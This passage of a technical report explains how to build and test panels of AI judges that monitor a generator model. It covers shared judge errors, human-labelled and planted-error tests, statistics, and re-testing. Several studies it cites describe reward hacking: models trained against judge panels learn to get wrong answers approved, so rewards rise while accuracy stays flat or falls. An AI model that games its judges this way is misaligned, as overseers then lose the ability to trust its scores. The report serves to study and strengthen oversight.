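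The reward models in a panel still shared some weaknesses. Training against a panel led an assistant to use lists in about half of its answers, compared with 8% of the answers in the preference data. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length, while those from models trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. All the reward models in the panel rewarded these changes.

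Averaging judges' scores can't remove an error that every judge shares. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as a panel of judges grows, a model trained on its average score approaches the best model by that score, including any bias in the average.

Using different developers' models hasn't solved the problem. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) rewarded a model with the average score of four judges from different families. The model's accuracy on GSM8K improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) warns that using different models doesn't guarantee different errors once training has searched for their weaknesses.

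Requiring every judge to agree didn't help either, because the model being trained learned to exploit errors that the judges shared. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained a Qwen model against a panel of one Qwen, one Llama and one Gemma judge, and accepted an answer only if all three approved it. The share of the model's wrong GSM8K answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%, while its accuracy didn't change. The share accepted by a larger Qwen judge not used in the training rose from 56% to 85%.

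These figures come from a setting where the model couldn't reason before answering and was right only about 20% of the time on the full test. A more accurate model gives fewer wrong answers that a judge could accept. In a smaller test with reasoning, where the model started at 84% accuracy and judged itself, acceptance exceeded accuracy by only 8.6 points after training, but the judge still accepted 54% of the wrong answers.

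Changing how the judge reached its verdict worked much better than adding judges. Zhou had a Qwen judge solve each problem without seeing the model's answer, and rewarded the model only if the two answers matched. Across three training runs, this judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Such a judge can accept a wrong answer only if it reaches the same wrong answer, and this one solved 93% of the problems.

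Having a judge write its own solution first can backfire when the judge is too weak. In a test on code, Zhou had judges pick the most convincing of 16 programs and measured how far their approval of the chosen programs exceeded the share that worked. Writing a solution first reduced this excess from 37.8 to 22.7 points for an 8B judge, but increased it from 58.8 to 63.7 for a 1.7B judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. A small judge is therefore a better source of rewards on a confirmed reversal, where it can usually find the answer itself.

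## Testing a mixed panel before relying on it

Last, the overseer runs the whole panel on answers that people have already marked right or wrong. In a hypothetical example, a generator gives 10,000 answers, and 500 of them are wrong. One subtask accounts for 500 of the answers and 200 of the errors. Checker A, a strong model, catches 250 of the 500 errors, including 80 of the 200 in that subtask. Checker B, a small model, catches 160 of the 200 in the subtask but only 40 of the other 300.

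| Where the overseer uses B | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| On all 10,000 answers | 200 | 950 | 17% |
| On the subtask only | 160 | 30 | 84% |
| Everywhere except the subtask | 40 | 920 | 4% |

Outside the subtask about 3% of answers are wrong, so B's flags there are barely better than random picks.

B is a useful addition to A on the subtask. Of the 200 errors there, A misses 120 and B misses only 40, so B catches between 80 and 120 of the errors A misses. If the two err independently, B catches 80% of them, or 96. Together they catch between 330 and 370 of the 500 errors overall, compared with 250 for A alone, and B adds at most 30 false alarms. The overseer has to run both on the same answers to find out where in that range the total falls, because it can't be calculated from their separate catch rates.

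Accuracy alone would hide B's weakness. B's verdicts are right on 87.5% of all answers and 86% of those in the subtask, while a checker that never objected would be right on 95% of all answers. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.19 for B overall and 0.71 on the subtask. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) counts a judge as reliable if it agrees with people on more than 80% of items and has a kappa above 0.6. This rule correctly rejects B overall and accepts it on the subtask, but only because of the kappa threshold, and it doesn't show how many errors B misses.

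### Fresh answers and human labels

The test needs new answers from the same mix of tasks as the real work. Answers that the overseer used to choose the checkers or tune their prompts will make the panel look better than it is. RAND's *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* found that automatic prompt optimisation often added noise or fitted its synthetic validation data too closely.

The overseer should test the panel's final verdicts as well as each checker's. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) points out that most individual decisions can be right while the way they combine is wrong. For example, if the overseer uses B only on the subtask, the result also depends on how reliably the router recognises it.

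People should supply the labels. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, tested whether models could label pairs in which one sentence is meant to be grammatical and the other ungrammatical. About 20 people had judged each of 348 English pairs. For 19 pairs, no more than half of the people chose the sentence the benchmark treats as correct. The table compares small groups of these people with a panel of Google, Anthropic and OpenAI models.

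| Judges | Agreement with the majority of the remaining people | Unsupported labels caught |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 86.9% | 47% |
| Majority of five people | 93.4% | 44% |
| Majority of three models | 94.9% | 11% |

The models scored well on agreement because they rarely objected and nearly all the labels were right. On the English pairs and a larger French set, ten other language models did 18.9 points worse on the valid pairs that a Gemini checker wrongly flagged than on the valid pairs it accepted. An overseer who let models clean up the test would therefore tend to delete the items that models find hard.

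Human labels can be wrong too, so the overseer should read the items that every checker got wrong before trusting the totals. On the subtask in the invented case, the two checkers would have at most 40 missed errors in common, or about 24 if they err independently.

### Planted errors

A good generator makes few errors, so finding enough of them takes a lot of labelling. At a 5% error rate, people have to label about 6,000 answers to find 300 errors. It takes less labelling to plant errors in correct answers, as OpenAI did with code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024).

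The test should also include harmless changes, to measure false alarms. *AgentSynth* (2025) did this with a checker that decides whether an agent has completed a computer task. The checker caught 88% of near misses and wrongly rejected 6% of harmless variants. In *EnterpriseSynth* (2026), a checker at first caught only 57–80% of planted errors, a weakness that correct examples alone would not have exposed. After repairs, it caught 98% of 44 planted errors. It may catch a smaller share of new kinds of error, since the developers had used planted errors to find what needed repairing.

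Planted errors can be easier to catch than real ones. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), every automated reviewer of scientific papers did worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions. Detection also depends on how the error was made. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of whether models can spot false citations, GPT-5.1 caught 85% of those made by altering citations but only 66% of those written by a language model.

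Planted errors can look natural and still cover too narrow a range. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), people mistook 83.7% of model-written bugs for students' work, but about two-thirds of the model-written bugs were of two kinds, while real students' bugs varied more. *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (2025) found that tests built mainly from models' mistakes missed many human-written bugs because the models' mistakes were so similar.

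Planted errors should resemble those of the model being checked. The best source is probably mistakes that model has already made, copied into similar answers. Somebody should also read the flags that don't match a planted error. In a small study of cross-model review, Song counted a reviewer's discovery of a genuine flaw already in the text as a false alarm.

Results on natural errors should be reported separately from results on planted ones, even if there are few natural errors. *More Rejective, Not More Discriminative* (2026) compared a reviewer that saw three steps of an agent's plan at once with one that saw a single step. On 31 natural errors, the three-step reviewer's catch rate was 9.7 percentage points higher, but the 95% confidence interval ran from −3.2 to 25.8, which is too wide to confirm the result on planted errors.

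### How many errors the test needs

If a panel misses a share *m* of errors, the chance that it catches all of *n* errors is (1 − m)^n. For *m* = 1% and *n* = 300, this is about 5%. So if a panel misses none of 300 errors, its miss rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. In general, this upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.

Here *n* is the number of errors in the sample, not the number of answers. A random sample of 300 answers from the invented case would contain about 15 errors. Even if all 15 were caught, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 18%.

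The overseer needs to know what share of A's misses B catches before deciding whether to add B. Labelling 200 answers from the subtask would reveal about 80 errors, of which A would miss about 48. If B caught 38 of those, the 95% interval for that share would be about 66% to 88%. That would be enough to show that B helps, but not that A and B err independently.

Tang and Qu's English test had too few errors to show whether their best model checker did better or worse than a panel of three people. They compared the two using F1, a score that combines the catch rate with the share of flags that are right. The checker scored 0.077 lower, but with only 19 unsupported labels, the interval for the difference ran from −0.304 to +0.150.

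### What to compare the panel with

A panel can catch more errors than its best member just by flagging more answers. To compare them fairly, the overseer should give the best single checker its best prompt and, if it reports confidence, lower its threshold for flagging answers until it raises as many false alarms as the panel.

The panel should also catch more errors than the same checker run twice. In the invented example, B would catch at least 80 of the 250 errors that A missed. If a second run of A caught a tenth of those 250, it would add only 25.

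Another alternative is a panel of the individually most accurate models. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) compared panels of five and seven judges on four datasets. Replacing one or two of the six most accurate models with models ranked 15th to 32nd made the panels' errors more varied and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points. This supports including weaker models, but the gain is small and came from a search, so it needs to be confirmed on new items.

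The last comparison is with spending the same money on human review. If A and B err independently, B's flags on the subtask lead to at most 126 extra reviews, which find 96 errors. If A raises no false alarms there, it accepts 420 subtask answers, 120 of them wrong. Reviewing 126 of these at random would find only about 36 errors. Reviewing all 420 would find all 120, so using B saves about 300 reviews but misses 24 errors. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm an error does.

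A checker that is good at finding errors may still save little work when the goal is to estimate the generator's accuracy. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, compared labelling a random sample of answers with using human labels to measure a checker's error rates and then correcting its verdicts. For equally precise estimates, the number of labels needed without the checker, divided by the number needed with it, is

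p(1 − p)(c − a)² / [p√(a(1 − a)) + (1 − p)√(c(1 − c))]²

where *p* is the generator's accuracy, *c* the catch rate and *a* the false alarm rate. The checker saves labels only if the result is above 1. For B on the subtask it is 1.02, so B would save almost nothing. Choi and colleagues found a result above 1 for only 6 of 56 pairs of models on the text benchmark MMLU-Pro, and for none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. The formula also leaves out the cost of running the checker.

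Using the human labels differently can save more human reviews. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) keeps the human ratings in the final estimate and uses the model's ratings to make it more precise. The number of human reviews needed can then fall towards n*(1 − R²), where n* is the number needed without a model and R² is the share of the variation in human ratings that the model's ratings explain. For B on the subtask, R² is about 0.5, so the overseer could need about half as many reviews.

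### What published evaluations disclose

One part of Google's FACTS leaderboard tests whether long answers stick to a supplied document. The first version used one judge each from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, partly because, as *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (2025) reports, models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average.

In late 2025, Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (*The FACTS Leaderboard*) changed the prompt and replaced all three judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. They first tested candidate judges on 320 responses that people had rated. The counts below are calculated from their published rates.

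| Judge | Bad responses caught, of 68 | Good responses wrongly flagged, of 252 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, old prompt | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-4o, old prompt | 20 | 29 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, old prompt | 19 | 54 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, new prompt | 33 | 42 |
| GPT-5, new prompt | 46 | 69 |

The new judges catch far more bad responses than the old ones, but they are right on only 76% and 72% of all responses, while a judge that accepted everything would be right on 79%. The researchers sensibly chose judges by a score that weights good and bad responses equally. But they don't report how many of the 68 bad responses both judges accept, which could be anywhere from 0 to 22.

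Cheng and colleagues compared a mixed panel with repeated use of one judge on short factual questions. Three gradings by Gemini 2.5 Pro produced the same ranking of the tested models as one grading each by Gemini, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4, so they kept the single judge. The matching rankings don't show which arrangement caught more errors.

Other evaluations report different parts of the test. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) compared three judges with their majority vote. The vote sometimes helped, but OpenAI's o3-mini-high beat it on one set of questions. The leaderboard uses a single judge to save money. *AMA-Bench* (2026) checked its Qwen judge on 300 human-labelled answers and reported how often it was wrong in each direction. It also compared the judge with four others, though agreement between judges is weaker evidence than human labels.

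*Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) compared four judges from three developers on just 41 outputs. It reports strong correlations between their scores, but the average differences in its table contradict one another, so at least some of the figures must be wrong.

### When to test again

Changing the generator, checker, prompt or mix of tasks can make an old test result misleading. In the invented case, if a new generator made only 20 errors on the subtask instead of 200, the share of B's flags that are right would fall from 84% to 25%, even if B's catch and false alarm rates stayed the same.

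Replacing a checker can change how many answers the panel flags, even if the new one is just as capable. Apollo Research (2026) had 16 models rate the severity of failures in 2,904 coding sessions on a scale of 1 to 10. Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to give harsher scores and Claude models milder ones. An overseer who swaps one for the other therefore has to reset the score that triggers an alert.

A new prompt can make one checker better and another worse. In Cheng and colleagues' test, changing the prompt raised the number of bad responses GPT-5 caught from 19 to 46 out of 68, but cut the number Gemini 2.0 Flash caught from 23 to 7.

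The best checker can also change with the task. In *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet was often the best single judge of whether a summary was faithful to its source, but one of the worst at judging whether the summary was complete. Gorbett and colleagues trained a detector to find errors that two models share, and its AUROC fell from 0.82 on familiar datasets to 0.64–0.66 on new ones.

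The overseer should record each model's exact version, the prompts and the test date, and run part of the test twice to see how much the verdicts vary. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (2026) acknowledges that its audit of model judges repeated no part of the test and did not pin the models' versions, which makes later changes hard to interpret.

Between full tests, it is a warning sign if the checkers agree more often without becoming more accurate. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (Dooskin, 2026) used a panel of repeated Gemini votes to predict which of two web page designs had done better in real trials. On 31 trials that had also been judged in an earlier run, the panel's unanimous verdicts were the same both times. But only 25 of its 33 unanimous verdicts were right, while always choosing the newer design would have been right in 31 of those 33 cases. Judges with different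 models or prompts also agreed closely with one another (kappa of 0.74–0.88) but much less with the real results (about 0.2).

Regular human review of unflagged answers can reveal this kind of failure. In the invented case, A and B together leave about 154 errors unflagged if they err independently, so a random sample of 300 unflagged answers would contain about 5 errors. If the panel starts to flag fewer answers but reviewers keep finding as many errors in these samples, the panel is probably missing a larger share of the generator's errors. Because 5 is a small number, the overseer should combine several samples before deciding, and repeat the full test if the pattern holds.
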